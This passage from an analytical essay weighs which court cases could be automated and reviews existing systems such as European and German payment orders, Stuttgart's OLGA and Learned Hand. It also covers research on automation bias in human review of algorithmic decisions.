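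Automating the choice of judge is more delicate. A program that learns to send cases wherever they finish fastest may send tenants to the judges who evict most quickly, and no single assignment would look wrong. Random assignment or a fixed rota avoids this problem and is easy to check, so there's little reason to use a learned model. The European Commission's draft guidelines don't treat case assignment as high-risk, so a court would have to impose this restraint on itself.

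It is harder to limit how summaries are used. Storey reports in *David Lammy considering bringing AI to the courts* that Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts, suggested that courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements for case management decisions. This seems reasonable if the judge only wants to know how many witnesses there are and how long they will need, but it's riskier for deciding which witnesses to hear.

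Suppose the delivery driver's statement mentions on its ninth page that two sacks of coffee smelled of mould. A summary that leaves this out contains no false sentence, so the judge has no reason to suspect it. AI can also add false information. Storey recounts how British police helped justify a ban on visiting Maccabi Tel Aviv fans with a report that mentioned a match between the club and West Ham that Microsoft Copilot had made up. A reader can look up a match, but only someone who knows the original statement can notice an omission. The court should therefore send its summary to both parties, since the café owner is most likely to notice that it omits the mould.

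A search for precedents can go wrong in a similar way. The program may return five real and relevant cases but miss a sixth that went the other way. If every judge in the country uses the same program, that sixth case could in practice stop being law without any court overruling it. Lawyers on both sides would normally find the cases that help their clients, but a café owner without a lawyer probably won't. Vos thinks there is probably no rule-of-law problem with judges researching the law using commercial tools such as Harvey and Legora. But he points out that these tools can also answer the ultimate question in the case, so a judge who only wanted precedents can easily get a suggested result as well.

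After a court rules against a café, a program can safely work out what the café still owes and send reminders. But if the program freezes the wrong bank account, the café may be unable to pay its staff until the bank releases the money. A person should approve any step that takes money or property.

Appeals need judges because an appeal can correct mistakes from all the earlier stages. Vos leaves open whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case. The more of the earlier stages a court automates, the harder it would be to do without that appeal.

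### The argument for automating small civil claims

Three senior British judges argued in 2026 that machines may come to decide some cases. They gave different reasons and would pick different cases.

Briggs argues that the courts lack capacity, so either AI decides some civil claims or people wait for years. The civil courts of England and Wales used to make an annual operating surplus of around £100 million, but the pandemic wiped it out. Taxpayers are unlikely to fund many more civil judges while the criminal courts have a worse backlog, and he rejects raising fees to deter claimants. Courts can use AI for research, summaries and case management, but he thinks this won't increase productivity nearly enough.

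Briggs leaves open whether AI should decide these cases, calling it a "democratic question" for the public and especially for taxpayers. He guesses that the average taxpayer may be happy for a robot to decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human if the case put their liberty, home or access to their children at risk, or threatened financial ruin. Between these, he sees a "hard-to-define threshold or spectrum" that may shift over time. He bases his guess on discussions during his review of the civil courts ten years earlier, so it's weak evidence of what the public wants now.

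Vos first considers how mechanical a decision is. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, an April 2026 speech in Edinburgh, Vos (2026) cites French academics from Le Club des Juristes, who recommend considering algorithms for personal injury compensation. They argue that the assessment becomes largely mechanical once a machine has access to every relevant past award. In August, Vos added medical negligence damages and share valuations in disputes with minority shareholders. He also mentioned that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention.

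The eBay comparison is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because eBay's users have accepted the platform's terms and its decision isn't a court judgment. Vos draws a similar distinction himself. He says the government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a final judicial decision is that person's last chance to challenge it. He would therefore allow machine-made judgments only with the parties' fully informed consent and after parliament has changed the law.

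The stakes of a case are often a poor guide to how hard it is to decide. The kettle may be worth £20, but the dispute could depend on whether the seller is lying about having tested it. An undefended claim for £500,000 needs only simple arithmetic, but it could bankrupt the debtor. Personal injury damages are also less mechanical than Vos suggests. A program can calculate lost earnings, but someone still has to decide how much pain the claimant is in and whether she would have been promoted. A court that used only Briggs's test would automate some cases that are hard to decide, and one that used only Vos's would automate some in which a mistake would be disastrous.

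Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, said in November that he could imagine AI as a specialist first-instance decision-maker, subject to review by a human court (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*). He gave regulatory, planning and welfare decisions as examples, and called low-value civil disputes "another obvious possible field of experimentation". He said more serious criminal cases were "plainly a very different matter". Automating welfare decisions would need care, because a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may be unable to pay the rent while waiting for the review.

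The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that AI would do "the laundry so that judges can do the art" (Legal Cheek, *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions*, 2026). On her account, AI wouldn't do any judging.

Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German expert platform, includes a "robot judge" for straightforward cases in its list of possible uses. The expected benefit is that judges would have more time for complex cases. They would gain that time only if the government didn't respond by appointing fewer judges.

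### Do the objections apply to easy cases?

Most objections to AI judges are about contested cases. Some of them are much weaker when nobody disputes the claim or when the decision is pure arithmetic.

One objection is that AI lacks the abilities that judging requires, however convincing its judgments sound. A judge has to understand what witnesses mean as well as what they say, work back and forth between the facts and the law, and exercise discretion. The judge also has to give reasons, and these limit the decision, because a result that no legal reasoning supports isn't lawful. A language model produces text from statistical patterns, so its stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. On this view, better models won't solve the problem, because machine reasoning differs in kind from human reasoning.

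This argument is mostly persuasive for contested cases, but the claim that no improvement could ever matter is harder to accept. If a program proved as accurate and fair as judges over many thousands of cases, many litigants might not care how it reached its decisions. Defenders of human judgment can reply that a court owes people a justification as well as a correct result, and that a good track record doesn't provide one.

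The objection hardly applies to the late-payment interest on the coffee. There is no witness to understand, and with rule-based software the stated reason is the real one, since the program added interest because the due date had passed. A language model drafting the same order could still produce made-up reasons.

A claim isn't necessarily sound just because the defendant doesn't respond. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the CJEU held that a court dealing with a payment order application against a consumer must be able to check for unfair contract terms without waiting for an objection, if it has the necessary facts and law. This rule doesn't apply to the coffee claim, which is between two businesses, but it means that a program can't handle every unpaid consumer debt by checking only dates and amounts.

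Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, defends human judges on moral grounds. He thinks AI cannot empathise with people, "with their aspirations, their failings and their follies", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Empathy matters a great deal when a judge decides whether a family can stay in its home, but it has almost no role in compensation for a late flight when the legislature has already fixed the sum.

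He also argues that people won't accept an adverse decision from a machine as readily as one from a human. This applies even to easy cases, because people can resent a correct calculation. Vos, by contrast, expects litigants to come to trust machines once these prove at least as reliable as judges. A court could test both predictions by surveying people who have lost. The answer may also depend on who loses, since an airline that owes compensation is unlikely to object that no human considered its position.

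Another objection is that a program lacks the authority to decide in the name of the state, which judges have because the state appointed them. This applies to the simplest payment order as much as to a murder trial, and making the program more accurate doesn't answer it. For undefended claims, at least, a statute can partly answer the objection by authorising the program and making an identifiable judge or official answerable for it. The same probably isn't true of contested judgments.

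Another objection is that judges would lose skills. Lord Sales described how lawyers learn by reading 50 cases until they sense which ones matter, and by drafting notes that someone more experienced criticises in detail. Hilborne reports his fear that if judges stop researching and writing, courts will insist on human checks while losing the people able to carry them out. Sales suggests giving a smaller "expert cadre" more intensive training, some of it without AI. Briggs has a similar worry about judges who only review drafts. This objection seems weak for undefended debts, since signing off 10,000 of them teaches a judge very little. It's much stronger for small contested claims, where a new judge can learn to handle witnesses while the stakes are low.

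### Seven criteria

These arguments suggest seven questions about any category of case:

- **Discretion:** does the law fix the result once the facts are known, or does it ask someone to weigh what is fair or reasonable?
- **Disputed facts:** do the parties agree on what happened, and do reliable records support it?
- **Credibility:** does the result depend on whether someone is telling the truth?
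- **Severity:** what is the worst that a wrong decision could do to this person?
- **Reversibility:** can the court put things right, and will anybody ask it to in time?
- **Consent:** have both parties knowingly agreed to an automated decision, with a realistic alternative?
- **Novelty:** have courts already settled the legal question?

A case should go to a judge if it involves substantial discretion, doubts about credibility, a new legal question or a factual dispute that the records can't resolve. Any one of these should be enough. A points system would be a mistake because a small sum at stake could offset doubts about a witness's honesty. For the remaining cases, the number of errors the court can tolerate depends on how severe and reversible their consequences are.

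If a program gets 1% of its decisions wrong, it makes 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 cases. In small debt claims, the court can repay the affected people who come forward, but in evictions, 100 households wrongly lose their homes.

Consent can make an automated decision more legitimate but not more accurate. Consent also means less when one party has no real choice. For example, a tenant who needs a home may sign whatever the landlord puts in the lease.

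### Four cases

| | Flight delay | Undefended debt | Contested eviction | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Little | Little | Often a lot | A lot |
| Disputed facts | Mainly the cause of the delay | None that the debtor has raised | Usually | Often |
| Credibility | Rarely matters | The court hears only one side | Often matters | Often matters |
| Severity | Low | Depends on the sum | Loss of a home | Loss of liberty |
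| Reversibility | High | High if the debtor finds out in time | Low | None for days already spent in jail |
| Consent | Realistic | None, as silence isn't consent | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Novelty | Usually low | Usually low | Varies | Varies |
| Oversight | On the loop for standard claims | On the loop with broad referral rules | A judge decides | A judge decides |

EU law sets a fixed sum as compensation for a flight delay, depending mainly on the distance. Public records usually show when the plane landed, so a program can decide a standard claim with a judge on the loop. German courts already use software for these claims, but judges make the decisions.

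The difficult part is the airline's defence that extraordinary circumstances, such as a storm, caused the delay. A judge should decide that, but could do so once for all 180 passengers on the same plane and let the program calculate what each one gets. This saves far more time than having a judge review 180 drafts. A mistake about the storm would affect all 180 claims, though, so the judge should take some care over it.

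An **undefended debt** involves even simpler arithmetic, but the court knows less. A debtor who doesn't reply may owe the money, be in hospital, or have thrown the letter away in a panic. The program can issue orders with a judge on the loop if the court writes broad referral triggers, which are rules fixed in advance that send a case to a judge. These should cover doubtful addresses, very old debts, consumer contracts with possibly unfair terms, and sums large enough to ruin the debtor. A large enough order can make somebody lose their home, even when the sum is easy to calculate. The coffee claim may meet none of these triggers, in which case the order can go out overnight.

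In a **contested eviction**, the landlord may say the tenant is three months behind with the rent, while the tenant says she paid one month in cash. A judge should decide whom to believe and, if necessary, whether it's fair to give her more time. If the court gets this wrong, a successful appeal may come too late, because another family has moved in. A program can add up the arrears once the judge has settled which payments count, but it shouldn't draft the result, since a draft that starts with an eviction order makes it harder to consider anything else. If the judge wants help with the writing, it's safer for the judge to write the judgment first and have a program check it for overlooked facts.

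**Bail** also requires the judge to predict whether a defendant will come back for trial or commit an offence in the meantime. A court can't easily find out how good risk scores are at this, because it never learns whether the defendants it detained would have come back. It therefore can't count the people it jailed unnecessarily. Supporters of risk scores can fairly reply that judges are biased and inconsistent too.

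A busy judge is also likely to follow a score without much checking. A court should keep a score out of the hearing until it has good evidence that the score improves its decisions. Software can still help outside the hearing, for example by collecting court records and reminding defendants of their trial dates.

The coffee claim becomes harder if the café owner replies that the coffee was mouldy, because the result then depends on photographs, a delivery note and what the driver remembers. The sum is still small, so the taxpayers Lord Briggs mentions might accept a robot judge, and it would still be the kind of case in which Lord Sales could imagine experiments.

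Arbitration offers one possible model. Vos describes an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025. It is meant for two-party construction disputes that are limited in value and decided only on documents. The AI drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews. If the wholesaler and the café owner both want a quick decision based on the photographs and the delivery note, a court could offer them something similar. If either refuses, a judge should hear the driver.

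## Learning from automated court procedures already in use

The local court in Stuttgart began issuing payment orders by computer in 1982, so courts have more than forty years of experience with software that handles undisputed claims. Most newer systems, including those that use language models, prepare a decision for a human to make. These systems' names don't reliably show how they work, so this table groups them by what happens to an ordinary case.

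| System | What the software does | Who acts before the result takes effect | How a party objects | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European payment order, where automated | Checks the claimant's form | Nobody has to | Within 30 days, without reasons | On the loop if a judge monitors it, otherwise a judge only on objection |
| German payment order | Checks the form and issues the order | Court staff, if there is a query | Within two weeks, then again after the enforcement order | Court officers on the loop |
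| Electronic court in Lublin, Poland | Processes claims for payment orders | Formally a judge or court officer | By opposing the order | In the loop on paper |
| Automatic online conviction, England and Wales | Convicts and fines | The accused, who must plead guilty and agree | By asking a magistrates' court to set it aside | A judge only on request |
| OLGA, Stuttgart | Finds facts in the file and fills in templates | Judges | By answering the court before it rejects the appeal | In the loop |
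| Learned Hand, Los Angeles | Drafts a tentative ruling | A judge | By arguing against it at the hearing | In the loop |
| American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | Drafts an award | A human arbitrator | On narrow grounds in court | In the loop |

### The European payment order, step by step

Suppose the coffee wholesaler is in Trieste and the café is in Vienna. The wholesaler can use the European payment order, a procedure for undisputed cross-border debts that the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006) set up in every member state except Denmark. It works like this:

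1. The wholesaler fills in a standard form with the sum, the interest, the reason for the debt and a description of the evidence. It doesn't have to attach the invoice, but it must declare that the information is true to the best of its knowledge.
2. The court examines the form under Article 8. It checks the formal requirements and whether the claim "appears to be founded", and it may automate this examination. If something is missing, it asks the wholesaler to complete the form. If only part of the claim qualifies, it offers an order for that part.
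3. The court issues the order, normally within 30 days, and has it delivered to the café.
4. The café has 30 days from delivery to oppose the order. It can use a form that comes with the order, and it needs neither reasons nor a lawyer.
5. If the café opposes, the claim moves to ordinary civil proceedings or the European small claims procedure, unless the wholesaler has asked to end the case at that point.
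6. If the café stays silent, the court checks the date of delivery and declares the order enforceable. The wholesaler can then enforce it in any participating member state.
7. After the deadline, the café can get a review only in exceptional cases. For example, the order may have arrived too late for it to prepare a defence, or the court may clearly have been wrong to issue it. The café has to act promptly.

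These steps don't require a judge to look at the claim before the café objects. Under Recital 16 of the European Union's regulation, the examination "should not need to be carried out by a judge". A court could have a judge monitor the orders, but the regulation doesn't require this. Without that monitoring, there is no judge on the loop, and debtors depend on noticing the order and answering it in time.

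The order must include a warning to the café that the court relied solely on the wholesaler's information and didn't verify it. This is unusually frank for a court document, and it helps anyone who receives the order. The regulation also includes rules meant to ensure that people receive it. For instance, a court may have the order left in a mailbox only if it is certain of the address.

These precautions don't always work. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) 1896/2006* (2015) describes two cases in which debtors had moved and the orders never properly reached them. The CJEU held that the regulation's opposition and review procedures didn't apply in that situation, so the debtors had to rely on national law. The Commission therefore wanted to clarify the review rules. Yet it concluded that automation was safe for defendants because they can easily object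 and the procedure ensures effective delivery. That reasonably describes how the procedure should work, but the report doesn't test whether unopposed orders were correct.

Its figures are mostly from 2012 and 2013, so they're better evidence of how such a procedure can work than of how this one works now. Courts received 12,000 to 13,000 applications a year. About two thirds went to Germany and Austria, the two countries the European Commission named as having automated the examination.

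Automation didn't guarantee speed. German courts issued an order in two to three weeks, but Austrian courts took up to four months. Belgium, with only 319 applications, took one or two weeks.

German courts sent 85% of applications back for completion or correction, and the Netherlands sent back 80%. The common reasons were formal defects such as a missing signature, an incomplete interest claim or an unpaid fee. Checks of this kind catch careless claimants, but not a careful one who claims money that nobody owes.

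The share of debtors who opposed the order ranged from 4% in Austria to around 16% in Germany and France and over 50% in Greece. The report's annex shows that Austria's rate rose from about 4% in 2012 (175 oppositions and 4,092 orders) to about 10% in 2013 (212 oppositions and 2,074 orders). A low rate may mean that almost everyone owed the money, or that some people never understood the letter. Some debtors oppose the order only to delay payment. The opposition rate therefore can't serve as an error rate, although a sudden change in it would be a good reason to look at some files.

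The procedure also fits badly with the rule in *Banco Español* that courts must be able to check consumer contracts for unfair terms. The European Commission thought the procedure complied, partly because a court with doubts can offer an order for a smaller amount. But the application form doesn't include the contract, so a program has little to check. In *Bondora* (2019), the CJEU held that a court may ask the creditor for the contract terms before issuing a European order against a consumer. A program could send that request by itself, but a person has to assess the reply.

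Some companies assigned their claims to a foreign firm so that the claims would count as cross-border. The European Commission read this as a sign that the procedure works well. It is also a sign that regular claimants will rearrange their claims to suit an automated procedure, and a court should expect this when it writes its own rules.

### Germany's payment orders

If the wholesaler and the café were both in Germany, the wholesaler would probably use the national payment order, the Mahnverfahren. Every German state has automated it, according to the European e-Justice Portal's official guide, *European payment order* (German page dated September 2025). The wholesaler would enter the sum and a brief reason for the debt, without evidence, and the court wouldn't examine whether the claim was justified. The European Commission noted that the software does look for anomalies in a claim, after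 which the court can propose a smaller order or refuse one. The software may therefore stop a claim that makes no sense on its face, but it can't check whether the coffee arrived.

The procedure excludes consumer loans with interest more than 12 percentage points above the base rate, claims where the creditor has not yet met its own obligations, and cases where the debtor's address is unknown. These exclusions work like referral triggers because they keep out claims in which the debtor's silence would be weak evidence of a debt. But since the court sees no documents, it largely has to trust the claimant about whether an exclusion applies.

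A German debtor gets two chances to object. The debtor has two weeks from delivery to oppose the payment order, and the court will accept a late opposition if it hasn't yet issued an enforcement order. The enforcement order has the same effect as a default judgment (a judgment for the claimant because the defendant did not respond), and the claimant can start collecting. The debtor can still object to the enforcement order within another two weeks.

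Debtors' second chance to respond seems to matter. In 2024, local courts in Bavaria closed 26,689 civil cases that had started as payment orders, according to Verkündung Bayern, the state's official publication site. In 6,402 of these, almost a quarter, a court had already issued an enforcement order. Many of those debtors had presumably missed or ignored the first letter. The figures don't include how many of those debtors turned out to be right, so we can't tell how many wrong orders the second letter prevented.

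A Rechtspfleger, a legally trained court officer who isn't a judge, normally handles queried applications. IWW, a German trade publisher, describes the procedure as completely automated unless the court has a query. So in practice, German court officers are on the loop only for the applications the software stops, and the rest go through without anyone reading them.

It would be hard for judges to review every payment order case at the present volume. North Rhine-Westphalia alone had 1,802,138 such cases in 2025, according to JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026), a table from the state's justice ministry. If a judge spent ten minutes on each, the state would need about 200 full-time judges for this work alone.

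The volume is also growing. Hesse had 614,987 cases in 2025, 43% more than in 2023, according to the Ministerium der Justiz und für den Rechtsstaat's *Übersicht über den Geschäftsanfall in der ordentlichen Gerichtsbarkeit* (2026). Mantseris (2025) found in *Überschuldungsindex 2025* that national numbers had already risen for two years running by 2024, and he treats them as an indicator of how well private households can pay their debts. The jump in Hesse may have other causes, though. The claimant's address determines which court is responsible, so a state's figures could shift considerably if a few large debt collectors moved their offices.

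The longest record comes from the court in Stuttgart, which has processed about 30 million cases since 1982 and issued over 20 million enforcement orders, according to Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024). The average time from application to enforcement order is 42 days, which is fast given that it includes the debtor's two weeks to object. Applicants can enter their claim on a website that checks it for plausibility as they type, and the court queries these applications much less often than paper ones.

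Businesses, lawyers, debt collectors and public authorities filed more than 95% of the state's 337,000 applications in 2023, mostly by electronic data exchange. Private individuals filed about 15,000. The procedure therefore meets the needs of regular creditors very well, but a typical debtor may encounter it only once in a lifetime.

Automation hasn't always reduced staffing either. Bavaria's audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, found that the state used clearly more staff on payment orders than it had in 2004, and more than other states did, even though applications had fallen and a growing share were processed fully electronically. In 2022, employees handling cross-border cases each received an average of 1.27 new files per day. A court with that much spare capacity could have its staff investigate a few unopposed orders each week.

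Nobody seems to have published how many of Stuttgart's 20 million enforcement orders were for money the debtor didn't owe, though the figure would be useful. The procedure is quick and cheap, and it has lasted for decades without losing political support, but a designer can't infer from this how often it's wrong.

### How fraudsters used Poland's electronic court

Poland's electronic court in Lublin issues payment orders in simple cases, using a system the justice ministry introduced in 2009. *All Rise For the Honorable AI*, by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, describes how swindlers exploited the system. Its account relies on Marcin Gorski, a lawyer and professor in Łódź who gives free legal advice.

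Dishonest businesses obtained people's personal data unlawfully, used it in false claims, and intercepted the resulting payment orders. They could do this because defendants didn't have to receive the papers in person. The most vulnerable victims were pensioners. Most victims sought help only several months into enforcement, when it was often too late, and some could no longer pay for their medication. The software missed signs that now look obvious, such as a single company submitting many similar claims, or the same handwriting on all the documents.

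This is one lawyer's account and contains no figures, so it doesn't show how common the fraud was. But the German and European procedures have the same weakness, because they also let a claimant get an enforceable order without evidence if the debtor stays silent. In Austria's national procedure, the court doesn't check the accuracy of an application either, but it fines claimants who try to obtain an order with false or incomplete information, according to the European e-Justice Portal. A fine should deter an established company, but it will deter a fraudster less if the company has no assets and its owner has disappeared.

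A judge or court officer already formally issues the orders in Lublin, but an invented claim for €300 looks much like a genuine one when someone reads it in isolation. The fraud becomes visible when someone compares a company's claims with one another, or notices that hundreds of its debtors never respond. A judge on the loop could spot these patterns more easily than one who reviews draft orders one by one, provided the court collects the figures by claimant.

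### Automatic convictions in England and Wales

The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 provides for something similar in minor criminal cases. It covers offences that can't lead to prison. The government named fishing without a licence and fare evasion on trains and trams as the first candidates. An adult accused of such an offence could plead guilty online and agree to an automatic conviction. The system would then record the conviction and impose a fixed fine, without a magistrate considering the case. If the conviction later appeared unjust, a magistrates' court could set it aside.

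Parliament approved this scheme in 2022, but it can operate only once ministers have brought the relevant section into force and made regulations that list the offences and set the fines. Anyone citing it as a working example should check that ministers have done both, because a scheme that isn't operating has no error rates to learn from.

If a passenger ignores the offer of an automatic conviction, the case goes to a human magistrate, whereas a café owner who ignores a payment order ends up with an enforceable debt. Letters sent to the wrong address therefore do much less harm under the automatic conviction procedure, although a magistrate can still convict someone who never received the papers.

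In an automated procedure for ticket offences, a passenger may plead guilty because the fine is small and the form is quick, without realising that a broken ticket machine could have been a defence. A fixed fine is also easy to calculate, but it ignores what the passenger can afford. A magistrate with enough time to read the case might have noticed either problem.

### OLGA and the diesel appeals

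OLGA is a program that helps judges at the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart with appeals by owners of diesel cars. The owners accuse manufacturers of fitting software that reduced emissions only during official tests. In 2023, the court had more than 13,000 of these appeals pending, and hundreds more arrived each month. Law firms reused the same text across documents, some over 180 pages long, and the few facts that distinguished one car from another could be anywhere in them.

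*Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes how the court and IBM dealt with this. Judges choose which facts OLGA looks for, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether there was a recall. OLGA searches the first judgment and both sides' arguments for these facts, then sorts the appeal into a category that the judges have defined. The judges can see where each fact appears in the file. Quite often OLGA can't assign a category because the documents contradict one another, so a judge does it.

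German law lets an appeal court reject a clearly hopeless appeal without a hearing. For these decisions, OLGA inserts details such as the purchase price and mileage into a template the judges have agreed on. A judge can check a mileage figure against the original page in a few seconds, so quick review is much less worrying here than for a free-form draft. Sorting is riskier, because a car in the wrong category may get the wrong template.

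The court had to hold back some of these functions soon after the launch in 2022 because an adviser to the CJEU had questioned the law behind the rejections. In 2023, the CJEU and then Germany's Federal Court of Justice changed that law, so owners could claim between 5% and 15% of the purchase price even if the manufacturer hadn't acted intentionally. Because judges made each decision, they could stop using the templates. An on-the-loop system would have kept rejecting appeals under the old law until someone stopped it. Courts that automate decisions need a person whose job is to watch for changes in the law.

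Under the new rule, OLGA now also has to help work out whether an owner has any loss left. If someone paid €30,000 for a car, has had €17,000 worth of use from it and could still sell it for €14,000, those two amounts total €31,000, so there's nothing to compensate. The project team arranged for OLGA to get the remaining value from a commercial database and apply the judges' formula. The arithmetic is easy, but the judge can't trace the database's figure to a page in the file. If the database overvalues one model, every owner of that model loses money in the same way.

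The court tested the extended procedure in 2024 on up to 100 cases per specialised panel, then gradually applied it to the rest. Of more than 28,000 appeals, fewer than 5,000 remained by autumn 2025. Spoenle plausibly credits OLGA with helping to reduce the backlog quickly. But the Federal Court of Justice had settled the main legal question, and new diesel cases dried up in 2025, so it's impossible to say how much of the drop is due to the software. The size of the backlog also doesn't show how often OLGA misread a file.

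The project may have gone well partly because judges worked on it from the start. They decided with the engineers what the program should search for and how the screen should look. Development took about six months, so the judges weren't given a program built to specifications from years before.

The local court in Frankfurt uses a similar program, Frauke, for claims by air passengers. It picks out details such as the flight and the length of the delay, and offers the judge standard passages for the judgment. The judge chooses the result, so this is also a judge-in-the-loop system. Spoenle mentions another such project, MAKI, for courts near major airports.

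### Drafts for judges and arbitrators

Learned Hand, the drafting program being piloted in Los Angeles, does much more of the judge's writing. It can handle requests to decide a case without a trial, disputes over what evidence to admit, and challenges to convictions. The pilot's price is $300,000, according to *Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026). Kralik is a retired Los Angeles judge who openly opposes the program, and he takes many of his facts from the Los Angeles Times.

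The district attorney and an anonymous judge both worry that reading a computer's draft ruling first could predispose a judge to its result. OLGA is less exposed to this problem because the judges settle the legal position for each category before the program fills in the facts. With Learned Hand, the judge may see a proposed outcome before forming any view of the case.

The head of the company hopes that people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. Kralik replies that trial judges should sometimes disagree on a new question, because their different answers help the appeal courts find a good one. He also fears that one programming error could affect an entire court. A consistent error is easier to correct than scattered human ones, but the duty to edit each draft doesn't ensure that anyone checks many cases for the same error.

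Kralik wants courts to tell the parties whenever a judge uses such a program, and wants judges to be free to refuse it. Both demands seem sensible, even to someone who likes the software. The parties are often the only people besides the judge who have read the file, so they're well placed to find mistakes in a draft if they know to look for them.

At the American Arbitration Association, a human arbitrator also reviews the AI's draft award. The parties agree to this process in advance, which removes some of the objections. But courts rarely reopen an arbitral award over a factual mistake, so any that the arbitrator misses will probably stand.

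Ultima Ratio, a Polish online arbitration court described by AlgorithmWatch, shows why announcements in this field should be treated with caution. It was supposed to automate 80% of case management and verdicts within a year of its launch in 2019, but five years later the system had still never run. The court's co-founder now plans to use language models to cut the time for preparing a decision by 90%.

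The other venture, ENOIK, opened an AI-supported arbitration court in early 2024. Its software suggests a result based on more than half a million past court cases, and an arbitrator then assesses the facts and the suggestion. ENOIK promises to resolve disputes within 40 working hours. The equality lawyer Anna Cybulko argues that people can't be held accountable for the result if such a system makes them work two or four times as fast as normal. Forty hours is plenty of time for an arbitrator with one case but not for one with 40 cases that week, so it's hard to judge the oversight without knowing the arbitrator's workload.

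### Court software in Brazil and China

Brazil's courts face a huge volume of cases, and many of their tools sort files. One of the best known, Victor, helps the Supreme Federal Court recognise appeals that raise a legal issue the court has already grouped under a common theme. Judges still decide the appeals. But as with OLGA, an appeal placed under the wrong theme may be decided on an issue it didn't raise, and the judge may not notice the mistake if the file is already labelled.

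Chinese courts have used software to suggest similar past cases, draft documents and warn judges when a planned sentence differs from the usual range. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI may assist judges but not decide for them, which places judges in the loop. But the warnings also let court leaders see which judges depart from the norm. A judge who expects to have to explain every departure may stop making them, so judges' freedom to reject suggestions depends on how courts treat those who do.

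### Estonia's robot judge

The most famous automated court, Estonia's "robot judge", probably never existed. In 2019, Wired reported that Estonia was planning one for small claims of up to €7,000. The story spread widely, often with the claim that the system was already in use.

In 2022, Estonia's justice ministry corrected the 2019 article about a robot judge. The ministry said it wasn't developing an AI judge to replace human ones, for small claims or for anything else, and was looking for ways to automate procedural steps. People still cite the robot judge as a precedent, so it's worth checking whether a proposal that mentions Estonia has any source later than the 2019 article.

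## Testing whether case-by-case review catches errors

Most systems now in use leave the final decision to a judge, on the assumption that a judge who sees every draft will correct the wrong ones. If judges don't correct them, their review delays the decision and adds a signature but offers little protection against errors. Researchers have studied how judges use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which is a related question. Their results are not entirely consistent and may not apply to drafted judgments.

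### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error, which Green (2022) distinguishes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the program gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. A judge makes an error of omission if she misses that a debt is too old to enforce because the program didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she signs an order for €20,000 when the invoice open on her screen is for €2,000.

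Selective adherence means following a system's advice when it matches one's prior view and discounting it otherwise. For example, a judge who thinks that most debtors are making excuses may approve drafts that favour the creditor with little scrutiny and search for faults in those that favour the debtor. This bias could go unnoticed because the judge may work hard and often disagree with the program.

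Both habits should show up in a court's override records, which list the drafts that judges changed. A judge with strong automation bias would override few drafts, and would override wrong drafts hardly more often than right ones. A judge prone to selective adherence would override some kinds of draft more often than others. Suppose a program drafts 1,000 decisions, of which 900 grant the claim and 100 refuse it. One judge changes 9 of the grants and 20 of the refusals, and another changes 26 of the grants and 3 of the refusals. Both have an override rate of 2.9%, but the first judge changes 20% of the refusals and 1% of the grants, while the second changes about 3% of each.

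Such records can raise a suspicion but can't confirm it, since even a lopsided one may only mean that the program handles refusals badly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is hard to prove without knowing the correct outcome, and for many decisions nobody knows it. They also note that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias, although some of its causes lie in the organisation that uses the system. A warning on the screen won't help much if the court expects its judges to get through 200 drafts a day. Automation bias is also the only psychological bias that the Act names, so a provider could comply without mentioning selective adherence.

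### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He objects that they all assume people can oversee these algorithms, when most of the research suggests people can't.

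Studies have found that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Explanations of an algorithm's recommendations can increase trust even in the incorrect ones. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate.

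Green also thinks that ineffective oversight makes mediocre programs easier to adopt and shifts the blame to whoever reviewed the decision last. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, the judge who signed the €20,000 order would probably take the blame, rather than the officials who bought the program and set the judge's workload.

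His main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court relied on judges' discretion to override the score and required that the score come with a list of known concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

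Green finds this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there's no reason to use one that may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway. He adds that people often don't realise an algorithm has affected their decision, so a judge's assurance that the score made no difference is weak evidence.

Case-by-case review only works if judges can tell a helpful score from a misleading one, and a list of warnings doesn't show that they can. The Wisconsin court could reply that a score, like a probation report, can be harmless in one case and useful in another. That seems right, but the reply also assumes that judges can tell which scores are misleading.

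Green's own evidence points to two opposite failures. The London officers trusted the machine too much. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. The judges' behaviour isn't automation bias, and teaching them to be more sceptical of the program could have made things worse.

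### What judges did with risk scores

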